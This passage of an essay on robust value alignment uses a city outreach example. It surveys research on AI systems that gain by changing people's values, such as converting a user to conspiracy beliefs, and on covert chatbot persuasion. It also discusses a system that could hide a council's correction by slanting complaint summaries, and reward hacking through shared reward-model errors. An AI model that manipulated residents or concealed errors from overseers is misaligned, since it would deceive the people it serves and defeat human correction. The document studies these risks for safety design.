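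Villin and colleagues provide some evidence on how training for the average compares with training for the worst case when conditions change. They used a three-round prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and trained one agent for the best average over nine partners and another for the best worst case. With those nine partners, the first agent had the higher average, 8.54 to 7.69. With 512 new partners who behaved fairly similarly to the originals, the worst-case agent was slightly ahead, 8.34 to 8.07. But its training had taught it mostly to defect and little about how to benefit from good partners, and its largest regret with the new partners was 9.00, compared with 5.63 for the other agent.

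Armstrong's argument is strongest when a designer has credences they are willing to defend, or when everyone affected accepts the same weights. Neither is true of the city. Suppose one council member puts 40 percent on v1 and the rest on v2, and another puts 80 percent on v1. The first should choose T and the second E. Averaging their weights gives 60 percent, which leaves T and M tied, but each member could ask why the other's view should count equally. M is not the best choice for either member, but for any weight on v1 between 40 and 80 percent, it is at most 1 point below the best plan, while T can be 1.6 points below and E 3.2. Minimax regret over this range gives both members a reason to accept M without first agreeing on a weight.

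Armstrong could reply that the council should keep talking until it agrees on the weights. That is good advice if its members think there are correct weights to find. But if they disagree because they represent residents with different values, setting the weights means deciding how much each group counts, and more evidence about health or freedom will not settle that. The city may also have to choose a plan before anyone has made that decision.

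## Keeping the set right when values change or the system changes them

Every rule so far sizes the set for the values people hold at one moment. The city's residents will change their views over the years for reasons unrelated to its AI system, and some may change their views because of the system. The set should usually follow the first kind of change. If it also follows the second, the system can make its own task easier by changing residents' views.

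### Values that drift on their own

Operations researchers are used to parameters that change over time. A retailer re-estimates demand every few months, and a planner looking further ahead uses a wider uncertainty set because more can change. Nohadani and Sharma (2016) mention time-varying uncertainty sets for such cases in *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*.

Both habits also apply to values. In the kidney study described earlier, Keswani and colleagues found that their models' predictions became less accurate over time for participants whose answers and decision models were unstable. The sessions spanned only about two weeks, so a city that surveys its residents once a decade should expect its information about some residents' values to become outdated between surveys.

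To choose the width of the set, the city needs to estimate how fast values change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates a society whose conditions follow a random walk (small steps in random directions) with occasional sudden shocks. If values moved this way, their typical distance from the starting point would grow with the square root of time. A set meant to last four years would then need twice the margin of a set meant to last one year, and a single shock could make either margin too small. Over decades, the population also changes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews surveys from many countries showing that generations raised with different levels of economic security hold different values. The city cannot yet survey many of the residents who will use a clinic built to last thirty years.

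Operations research offers less guidance on what to do with the old values. If an engineer finds that a beam has weakened since the last inspection, the new measurement simply replaces the old one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example in which replacing the old value with the new one doesn't work. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her second request is more recent, but it doesn't show that the first was an error.

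The city could be in the same position. It might promise the residents who hold v3 (freedom from interference) that nobody will visit them uninvited, and learn from a new survey five years later that most of them no longer mind. That wouldn't settle whether the promise has lapsed. Tomašev and colleagues take one answer from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, which is to weigh the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. On that view, a new survey adds members to the set without removing the old ones, and the set keeps growing until someone decides when old values stop counting.

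### Paying to shrink a set

Operations researchers have themselves relaxed the assumption that the decision leaves the set as it was. In a problem with a decision-dependent set, the planner solves

max over x in X of [ min over u in U(x) of f(x, u) ],

where U(x) means that the decision x can change the size or shape of the set. Researchers in stochastic optimization, which works with probabilities instead of sets, had studied decisions that affect uncertainty since at least 1998. Lappas and Gounaris (2018), in *Robust Optimization for Decision-making under Endogenous Uncertainty*, point out another benefit of such sets, which is that the planner can stop guarding against parameters that the chosen decision has made irrelevant.

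Nohadani and Sharma illustrate the idea with a driver who wants the shortest route from A to B. Any road may be up to 50 percent longer than its nominal length. Under a budget of uncertainty, one road can lengthen by the full 50 percent, or several roads can share that total. The planner may also improve one road, which cuts its maximum increase from 50 percent to 10 percent.

| Method | Route | Nominal length | Worst case |
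|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore uncertainty | A–C–B | 95 | 127 |
| Ordinary robust planning | A–E–F–G–H–B | 97.4 | 110.15 |
| Robust planning with one improvement | A–E–C–B | 95.3 | 108.1 |

The third route uses the long road from C to B, which has a nominal length of 64 units. Ordinary robust planning avoids that road because it could grow to 96. After the improvement it can grow only to 70.4, so the planner gets a better worst case and almost the shortest nominal length. *Optimization under Decision Dependent Uncertainty* (Sharma and Nohadani, 2016) describes a version in which the improvement has a cost. In this example, the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than about 2 units, the difference between the last two worst cases.

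These problems are harder to solve than ordinary robust ones. Nohadani and Sharma prove that the problem is NP-complete even when the objective, the constraints and the decision's effect on the set are all linear, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their proof encodes a standard logic puzzle in the uncertainty set. The puzzle asks for a way to make every condition on a list true at once. Each condition is represented by an uncertain number between 0 and 1, and a decision that makes the condition true forces its number to 1. The worst case reaches its highest possible value only if every number is forced to 1, so a method that always solved the planning problem quickly would also solve the puzzle quickly.

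*A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Lefebvre, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) treats problems in which the decision affects the set of possible parameters as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader picks the decision, and the follower then picks the worst parameters that decision allows. This approach is usually slower than the standard method if the parameters can vary continuously. When some of them can take only whole values, the standard method doesn't apply, and the leader-follower approach was faster than the established alternative.

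### The same formula applied to people

A designer could use this formula for the city by letting the system spend effort y on narrowing the admissible set V:

min over x and y of [ cost of y + max over v in V(y) of the regret of x under v ].

Removing v3 cuts the smallest maximum regret from 8 points to 3, or from 0.8 of the range to 0.3. If a publicity campaign could persuade the holders of v3 to drop it, the system would gain by running the campaign as long as it cost less than 5 points. The earlier opt-in plan, which lowers the regret to 4 without changing anyone's mind, would be better only if the campaign cost more than 1 point.

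The residents who held v3 would be worse off by their original standard, because the city would switch from T, which scores 2 under v3, to M, which scores 1. The formula shows an improvement only because nobody holds v3 anymore. Regret would fall to zero if everyone came to hold the same value function, whichever one it was.

Improving a road is prudent because the driver wants to reach B whether or not the road is improved. The road's length matters only because it affects how easily the driver gets there. A value function defines the goal itself, so a system that changes its value function also changes the standard for judging whether it did well.

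Some ways of narrowing the set are legitimate. Nohadani and Sharma also give the example of a medical test, which costs money and reduces uncertainty about a patient without altering the illness. Similarly, a survey can reduce uncertainty about residents' values without changing them. The city may also change some minds properly. If residents hold v3 because they wrongly believe that outreach workers report to the police, telling them the truth helps them. But the formula can represent a survey, an honest correction and a manipulative campaign in the same way, as a cost followed by a smaller set.

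### Eight ways to judge a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues study this problem in a model they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, a system moves between states of the world and one fixed reward function scores each step. The dynamic version adds θ (theta), the person's cognitive state, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same person can score the same step differently when their θ changes. The system's action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach.

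In Carroll and colleagues' main example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, and his original self scores each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a believer, who scores each further showing at 100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, its total is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and positive from the third onward. Over any period longer than two steps, its best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. They also prove a more general result for permanent changes in a person. If the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average than the original person ever could be, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change.

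They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Favors making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores what earlier selves thought of the influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Tends to lock in the starting values |
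| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Gives up on helping people improve, and can still favor influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if their values follow the course they would have taken anyway | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later steps | Weakens the system and still allows some influence |
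| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each comparing the result with inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |

Several of these resemble methods in use. Recommender systems trained on clicks come close to real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is similar to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain flattery and deception in chatbots.

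Under initial reward, the system scores everything by Bob's starting values, so it gains nothing from changing the standard. But if Bob is already a believer when the system first learns his values, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. The system can also push people away from the values it serves. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that follows this ambition urges him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates the life, but the system still keeps him working as one.

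Shortening the system's planning horizon does not solve the problem either. A system that looks one step ahead would not convert Bob, because the first showing lowers the reward by 100. But it will offer clickbait, which people enjoy at first and which later makes them distrust every recommendation. A system with a longer horizon would account for that later distrust and avoid clickbait.

ParetoUD (Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable) is the closest of the eight objectives to a robust rule. It first keeps only the policies that every reachable version of the person thinks are at least as good as inaction. It then removes any policy if another remaining policy is better for some version and worse for none. The status quo test for the city worked in much the same way, and it blocked every kind of outreach when v3 was in the set. In Bob's case, ParetoUD also allows only inaction. Carroll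 and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are so cautious that they often allow only inaction.

Their small, made-up examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. More basically, we can't tell from the scores alone whether an influence is bad. A child who hates piano practice and comes to love it could have exactly Bob's scores, and most parents would approve. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by changing the story in their example while keeping its mathematics. So no sizing rule that uses only the scores in the set can distinguish teaching from manipulation.

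Kanwal and Tran start from this result and say that robustness alone "collapses alignment into triviality", because inaction always passes the ParetoUD test. They would let the system improve people's lives but limit how it may change the people themselves. One limit caps the conflict it may create between a person's short-term wants and long-term values, and another caps how much the person may come to regret the whole course of events. Each cap needs a number, so the designer has to choose how much influence is acceptable instead of how large a set should be.

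### How much AI systems can change people's minds

How much these incentives matter in practice depends on how persuasive AI systems are. They are now more persuasive than experts in open argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people arguing for policy positions in text conversations with members of the public. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, an AI system raised more than three times as much in real donations to charity as professional canvassers did.

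The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again after a median of ten months.

Covert influence in everyday use looks much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unaltered chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no measure of opinion, eight weeks of covert argument produced a shift of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

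Covert argument did little partly because it had few openings. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer people toward economic topics. But rarity explains only part of the gap. On the full attitude scale, the estimated effect on people who did get a covert argument was still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to go on using it. (The comparison somewhat flatters open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that much of it would fade.)

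This should reassure the city only to a limited extent. A system that arranges health outreach already talks to residents about it, so it wouldn't have to wait for the subject to come up. Velez and colleagues also told their chatbot to be restrained and didn't train it to persuade, whereas a system that benefits from a smaller set might learn whatever persuades people. On the other hand, both experiments measured opinions about policies, and values may be harder to change. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) provides some evidence that values can change too. It reports that short conversations changed people's moral judgments in the intended direction and that the changes lasted.

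Even a small effect can matter if the sizing rule has a sharp threshold. Under the 90 percent coverage target, a shift of 1 point could remove v3 from the set and change the city's choice.

### Freezing the set

The simplest protection is to fix the set before the system starts work. Then the system could not reduce its regret by persuading people to abandon v3, because it would still count v3 whether or not anyone held it.

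Freezing the set removes that incentive but leaves others. If residents who hold v3 refuse to open the door, outreach improves health less, so a system that serves v1 (total health) still has an incentive to change their minds. The date of the freeze also matters because, if residents have already spent years with similar systems, a set frozen today preserves whatever influence those systems had, as in the case where Bob was already a believer.

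The longer the set stays frozen, the more it may hold people back. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, each person has an AI assistant that keeps a record of their values and pulls them toward that record with strength α. The assistant updates the record at a rate λ, and people adapt to the conditions around them at a rate w. If conditions move at a steady speed s and everyone in the group holds the same values, the equations settle at a constant gap between people's values and their conditions:

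gap = (s/w) · (1 + α/λ).

With no assistant, the gap is s/w. The gap is twice as large if the assistant pulls as fast as it updates, and eleven times as large if the assistant pulls ten times as fast as it updates. If the assistant never updates, the gap grows without limit. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment to fixed values risks locking those values in, and that assistants which adapt may reduce the risk.

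The model assumes that certain values suit any given conditions best, so falling behind is a loss. Someone who thinks that certain values are right under all conditions would welcome some lag. Tomašev and colleagues themselves accept that resisting social change can sometimes be a moral duty.

Updating the set is also risky, because new surveys reflect the system's influence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them in their output, and then learn the reinforced beliefs from new data. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that regular retraining would prevent lock-in, since a person whose values are already locked in may ask to keep them.

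The city could try to separate drift from influence by keeping the system out of some neighborhoods and surveying them too. If support for v3 fell equally everywhere, the system would probably not be the cause. If it fell only where the system operated, the city could leave v3 in the set. This approach applies the natural shifts objective and shares its drawback of ignoring any improvement the system makes to people's values. Residents also talk to their neighbors, so the system's influence may spread into the comparison group.

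Small effects would be hard to detect in this way. Velez and colleagues' estimate of 1 point came from 2,566 people and had a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7. Because precision improves with the square root of the sample size, a study like theirs would need about 19,000 people to distinguish a 1-point shift from no shift. Few cities could survey that many residents each time they updated the set, and a shift of that size can change the result of a coverage rule.

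### Counting only the changes people endorse

Designers could instead update the set for changes that people approve of and ignore the rest. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, has working criteria for telling the two apart. A change doesn't count as distortion if the user thinks about the AI's perspective, integrates it with care and feels that the new view is authentically their own. It also doesn't count if the AI corrected a factual mistake on which the user's old view rested.

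The difficulty is deciding which version of the person should endorse a change. Kanwal and Tran's test for regret uses the person's final preferences. Bob the believer has no regrets, so a thorough conversion would pass. They also want explicit bounds on manipulation, but then the bounds, rather than Bob's endorsement, have to rule out a conversion like his. Asking Bob's original self would reject some good changes, since people often can't appreciate a good change until they have made it. If both selves must agree, the rule is unanimous consent again, and it will block much of what a teacher or therapist does.

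People may also be poor judges of how their minds were changed. Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked their conversations and found that the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the speaker had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with listeners feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. A resident could sincerely report learning something from a conversation full of errors, and so pass the test in *Who's in Charge?*. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists how to reliably separate moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open research question.

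It may be easier to get agreement on methods before the system starts work. The city could ask residents what kinds of influence they would accept. They might allow accurate information from a named source but not hidden advocacy. Independent reviewers could then check transcripts against those rules, and Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's text. The reviewers wouldn't have to decide which of Bob's selves is right. But they would miss any influence the residents hadn't thought to forbid, such as a large number of true but one-sided facts.

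### Leaving influence out of the objective

A third approach lets the system affect people but gives it no credit for doing so. When the system compares plans, it must assume that the set will be the same whatever it does. In the city's formula, this means the system chooses x while someone else chooses y.

Kanwal and Tran's model allows for this division by separating the actions the AI chooses from the structure of the interaction, which designers and institutions control. That structure includes how the AI presents options and what it asks. The city could let the system rank outreach plans but leave the wording of surveys and leaflets to staff who answer to the council. The staff might manipulate residents too, but residents can vote the council out.

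A system that gets no credit for influencing people's values can still influence them. A plan that sends friendly nurses to every door may weaken support for v3 even though nobody chose it for that reason. Designers could forbid any plan that would alter people's values, but that is constrained real-time reward, which allowed only inaction in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Removing the incentive to influence values is still worthwhile, because an optimizer with that incentive selects whichever effect lowers its regret the most, while accidental effects have no particular direction.

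### Letting the council correct a mistake

A system can also do harm by keeping the set as it is. Suppose the staff misread the survey, and the residents they recorded as holding v3 object only to visits without an appointment. Then v3 should never have been in the set. Once the council discovers the mistake, it will remove v3, and the city will switch from T to M.

If the system writes the summaries of residents' complaints, it can affect whether the council finds out about the mistake. The system still uses all three value functions, and by that standard the correction would raise the largest regret from 8 to 9 and reduce the lowest score from 2 to 1. Minimax regret and maximin would therefore both favor a summary that hides the mistake. A larger set makes this problem more likely, because each extra member is another value function the system may defend after its designers have given it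 up.

Changing the baseline can help protect corrections, but only when the set already contains a value function that favors them. Suppose the designers set each value function's zero at what would happen if the council followed its normal course, including any corrections. The zero is then M. Preventing the correction would keep T, which is 2 points worse than M under v1, 3 points better under v2 and 1 point better under v3. A maximin system would leave the council alone because T scores below zero under v1. If the designers had left v1 out and the council later tried to correct that error as well, T would score above zero under both remaining value functions, and the system would prevent the correction.

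Freezing the set increases the danger if the system treats the frozen set as a goal to defend. The council can avoid this by freezing the set only against changes the system causes, and keeping the power to add and remove members itself. If v3 is in the set because residents hold it, the council has enough reason to remove it if a new reading of the old survey suggests they didn't, or if support also falls in neighborhoods the system has never contacted.

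## Checking for strategic reports, shared errors and missing values

The council can correct the set only if it finds out that something is wrong with it, and solving the protected problem will not reveal that. The worst case is just the lowest score an option gets from any value function in the set, though robust planners often describe it as the choice of an adversary who wants the decision to fail. With v1 (total health) and v2 (gain to the worst off) in the set, the worst case for M is 7, from v2, and the worst case for T is 6, from v1. When Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) optimized a language model for the worst case in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, they used the lowest of five scores.

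The adversary chooses only from the set it is given. A planner can therefore solve the robust problem exactly and still have no protection against someone who misreports scores to get a better plan for themselves, an error that every member of the set shares, or a value that no member includes.

### Gaining by misreporting

Suppose the city builds its set by asking the holders of v1 and v2 to score each plan from 0 to 10. If they are honest, maximin chooses M. If v2's holders report M as 5 instead of 7, M's lowest score drops to 5, below T's lowest score of 6, and the city chooses T. v2's holders gain 3 points by their true scores, while v1's holders lose 2. The same lie works under minimax regret, because it raises M's largest regret from 3 to 5 while T's stays at 4. It also works under the weighted average with 65 percent on v1, because M falls from 7.65 to 6.95 while T stays at 7.4.

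Checking the rankings would not expose the lie, since v2's holders still put T first, M second and E third. Enlarging the set would not correct the lie's effect either. If the designers suspect exaggeration and add the true v2 alongside the reported version, the set contains everyone's true value function, so its coverage is perfect. But M's lowest score is still 5, and the city chooses T.

The holders of v1 can do the same. If they report both M and T as 1, maximin and minimax regret both choose E, which gives them 10 instead of 8 and leaves v2's holders with 2 instead of 7. If both groups report 0 for every plan except their favorite, all four plans tie under either rule, including no outreach, which both groups rank last.

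Economists have known since the 1970s that strategic misreporting is hard to prevent. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that pick one winner from people's rankings and can elect any of at least three options. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting their ranking under such a rule, it must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favorite always wins.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extended this to the usual way of training chatbots, which relies on people (labelers) comparing pairs of responses. They call a method strategyproof if no labeler can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. They show with a small example that MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler, is not strategyproof. One labeler cares only about a first feature, and another cares equally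 about that feature and a second one. Response A has 0.5 of each feature, and response B has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. With honest reports, A gives both labelers 0.5, while B gives the first labeler 0.75 and the second 0.375, so the method picks A. If the first labeler instead pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A's reported score for that labeler falls to 0 and the method picks B, which gives them 0.75.

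Methods that maximize the average can fail even more badly. In another example, all labelers but one care about a feature that only response A has. The remaining labeler cares about a second feature. Response B has a tiny amount of that feature and a lot of a third, which nobody cares about. If the remaining labeler claims to care intensely about the third feature, the method picks B, and the average reward falls from near its maximum to almost zero.

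### What honest reporting costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. For example, suppose ten people each have a different favorite, worth 1 to them, and all share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each, while everything else is worth almost nothing. Choosing the shared second choice gives a total of 9.9, while choosing any one person's favorite gives about 1. Randomizing doesn't help, because the only strategyproof rules it adds are mixtures of dictatorships and rules confined to two options.

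A method can avoid this result if some kinds of disagreement cannot arise. Suppose three residents want 2, 5 and 12 home visits a year, and each prefers numbers closer to their own. If the city uses the average, the third resident can raise it from 6.3 to 12 by reporting 29. If the city uses the median, it stays at 5 for any number above 5 that the third resident reports.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that takes the median of people's weights separately for each feature, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. It assumes that the system can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Under that assumption, a labeler can never gain by lying if the weights are known exactly. If the method has to estimate them from people's comparisons, a labeler can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The city doesn't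 meet the assumption, because no plan scores 10 for both total health and gain to the worst off.

Another way to discourage exaggeration is to ignore how strongly people feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that count only which side each person takes on each question. One such rule, random dictatorship, picks a person at random and follows their preference. With the shares used earlier (60 percent of residents hold v1, 30 percent v2 and 10 percent v3, freedom from interference), the city would choose E, T and N with those probabilities. It would never choose M, because M is nobody's favorite. The expected scores are 7.8 under v1 and 4.2 under v2, both lower than M's 8 and 7. Only v3's holders do better than under M, with 1.6 instead of 1.

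Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people care very strongly about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. But the loss was limited in four sets of real judgments about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and responses from language models. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction and differed in how much they cared. A city where v3's holders care intensely about uninvited visits could be closer to the bad case.

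Researchers disagree about how easily people can manipulate ordinary training. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that it is strategyproof if labelers make no errors and the system later faces the same comparisons it was trained on. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that labelers can gain by misreporting, because training implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many rivals it beats. The two findings are compatible if the difference lies in how people use the system, since a chatbot chooses among countless possible responses, not just between the pairs it has already seen. The same review lists minimax regret among rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging, but in the city it is no harder to manipulate than maximin.

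Designers can also settle for limiting how much people gain by misreporting. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) considers strict strategyproofness too restrictive and instead bounds a group's possible gain. Another option is to use payment schemes such as Bayesian truth serum, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes and which can reward honest answers even when nobody can check them. Such payments may suit paid annotators better than residents, since a small payment is unlikely to outweigh a strong interest in which plan the city adopts.

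The designers can check incentives by calculating the most each group could gain by lying. They take plausible honest scores, try many false reports for each group and see which plan the rule would choose. Under either rule for the city, v2's holders could gain 3 points and v1's holders 2. The designers should run this check before the survey, when they can still change the rule. They can also keep each group's scores private until everyone has answered, because exaggeration is riskier for people who don't know what others will report. For example, if v1 gave T only 1 point, v2's holders could report M as 0 in the hope of getting T and end up with E, which they score at 2.

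The check assumes that people lie to get a plan they prefer. A saboteur who wants the program to fail may submit reports that self-interest can't explain. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat sabotage as a separate problem, which other researchers approach by assuming that a limited share of the data is corrupt.

### Evaluators that make the same mistake

The city's set can be misleading even when people report honestly. A reward model is used in place of people's judgments, and *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out that training favors the responses the model overrates, so it amplifies the model's errors instead of averaging over them. This is called over-optimization. An obvious defense is to train several reward models and treat them as an uncertainty set.

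Coste and colleagues tested this defense by treating a large reward model's scores as the true ones. They used that model to label pairs of responses, deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels in some experiments, and trained five smaller reward models on the same data from different random starting points. A language model then produced up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one that scored best. Choosing by the lowest of the five scores prevented over-optimization, and with noisy labels the final true score was about 75 percent higher than with a single reward model. Choosing by the average still led to over-optimization when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score reduced over-optimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for departing from the original model.

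Their argument for the worst case requires at least one of the five reward models not to overrate the response. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that this condition often fails. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models built on different language models disagreed more than half the time. Combining reward models from different language models worked better than combining those from the same one, which shared more errors.

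Neither kind of combination eliminated the problem. Systems trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, systems trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chat assistants overused formulaic answers, yet all the reward models in the group gave these outputs high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum worked less well than other ways of combining scores. They first had to fix the arbitrary zero described earlier, because adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how it compares the answers.

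Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure how much shared errors matter. They treat each evaluator's score for a response as the true quality plus an error. If J evaluators have errors of the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error in their average score has variance σ²/J_eff, where

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

is the effective number of evaluators.

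| Evaluators | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Ten evaluators whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.8 independent evaluators, and adding more with the same correlation can't raise that number above 2. Afrin and Shihab found that four real evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The probability bounds in an earlier section also weakened quickly when errors were correlated.

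Disagreement among the evaluators cannot reveal the error they share. If five evaluators all give a plan 8, its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 and all five may overrate it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that adding any pattern of errors that averages zero across responses to the true quality, and subtracting it from every evaluator's error, leaves every score the same. No calculation that uses only the scores can therefore tell the two situations apart. Evaluators that agree may all have learned the same mistake, and the average of evaluators that disagree a lot may still be very accurate.

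Searching through more options makes the problem worse. If a system considers K options and picks the one with the highest average score, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overstatement of its quality is at most

√(2v · log K),

where v is the variance of the error in the average score. (An error that affects all the options equally is extra, but doesn't change which one wins.) The expected loss compared with the best of the K options is at most twice this amount. For ten evaluators with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the limit on the overstatement is about 2.0 points for 32 options, 2.8 for a thousand and 3.9 for a million. With independent errors it would be only about 1.2 points for a thousand. The formula assumes that very large errors are rare and that the evaluators stay equally reliable as the search goes on. A system that learns to exploit them during training can violate the second condition.

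Afrin and Shihab's simulations stayed within the bounds in all 120 combinations of settings. They also tested five real evaluators on school mathematics problems, choosing among 32 answers from a small language model. Using all five instead of one raised the share of correct choices by about 3 percentage points and reduced the overstatement. More complicated ways of combining the scores did not clearly improve the choices over a plain average. The average picked a correct answer for 10 percent of the test problems. For another 27 percent, a correct answer was available but the average picked a wrong one. The model rarely solved these problems, so the experiment is weak evidence about stronger systems.

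Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They consider a system optimized for the average of n reward models drawn independently from the same training process. As n grows, the result approaches what the system would achieve with the average of all the reward models the process could produce, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If that average is biased, the system converges on the biased target. They also show that the harm from errors can grow exponentially as designers let the system move further from the original model.

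Designers can make errors less alike by giving each model different data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train each model on a separate part of the data and use the worst case across the models. According to their theory, designers should use the smallest number of models that guarantees a cautious estimate, because each extra model leaves less data for the others. The separate parts still come from the same pool of people, so an opinion or misunderstanding common to the pool will affect every model.

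### Anchors outside the set

Finding shared errors requires an anchor, meaning a measure of quality that does not come from the evaluators. Noise in a single anchor looks exactly like an error that all the evaluators share. Afrin and Shihab avoid this problem by using two anchors whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the evaluators' errors. Such anchors are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two outside evaluators from different model families, the correlation between the evaluators' scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Their guarantee for the mathematics problems was also too loose to be useful, because they had only 80 pairs of answers and needed about 100,000.

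As a more modest check, the city could interview randomly chosen residents who were not in the original survey before it adopts a plan, and compare their opinions with the scores that the reward models predicted. If the original online survey missed people without internet access, a second one would probably miss them too, so the interviewers should reach people in some other way. They should ask about the chosen plan and some rejected ones, because a search tends to select plans that the models overrate. Some overstatement is normal when a system picks the highest of many noisy scores. If it is much larger than the formula allows given the estimated variance, the evaluators probably share an error that the estimate missed.

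### If there is no true score

Coste and colleagues, Afrin and Shihab, Monteiro Paes and colleagues, and Barla and colleagues all assume that each response has a true score. The council may reject this assumption for values. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), when annotators inherently disagree, training a reward model combines their preferences as well as estimating them.

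Many of the results still hold if the designers apply them to one value function at a time. Suppose five reward models predict how v2's holders would score a plan. Those people can say whether a prediction is wrong, even if nobody can say whether v2 is the right value function. Agreement among the five models still cannot rule out a shared error, and a longer search will tend to find plans that all five overrate. Ten near-copies of a reward model are also still weak evidence that the set is wide enough.

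The case for averaging does not carry over in the same way, because averaging v1 and v2 only produces a blend, as an earlier section explained. The effective number is also the wrong way to count people. Ten residents whose opinions have a correlation of 0.5 may provide about as much evidence as two independent witnesses, but the plan still affects all ten, and each has the same claim to a say.

### Values that no member contains

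A set can represent every value function on the list accurately and still omit something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a world with L attributes. People want more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from increasing forever. The designers give a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to improve that objective.

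Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could take resources from a missing attribute and use them to raise one in its objective.

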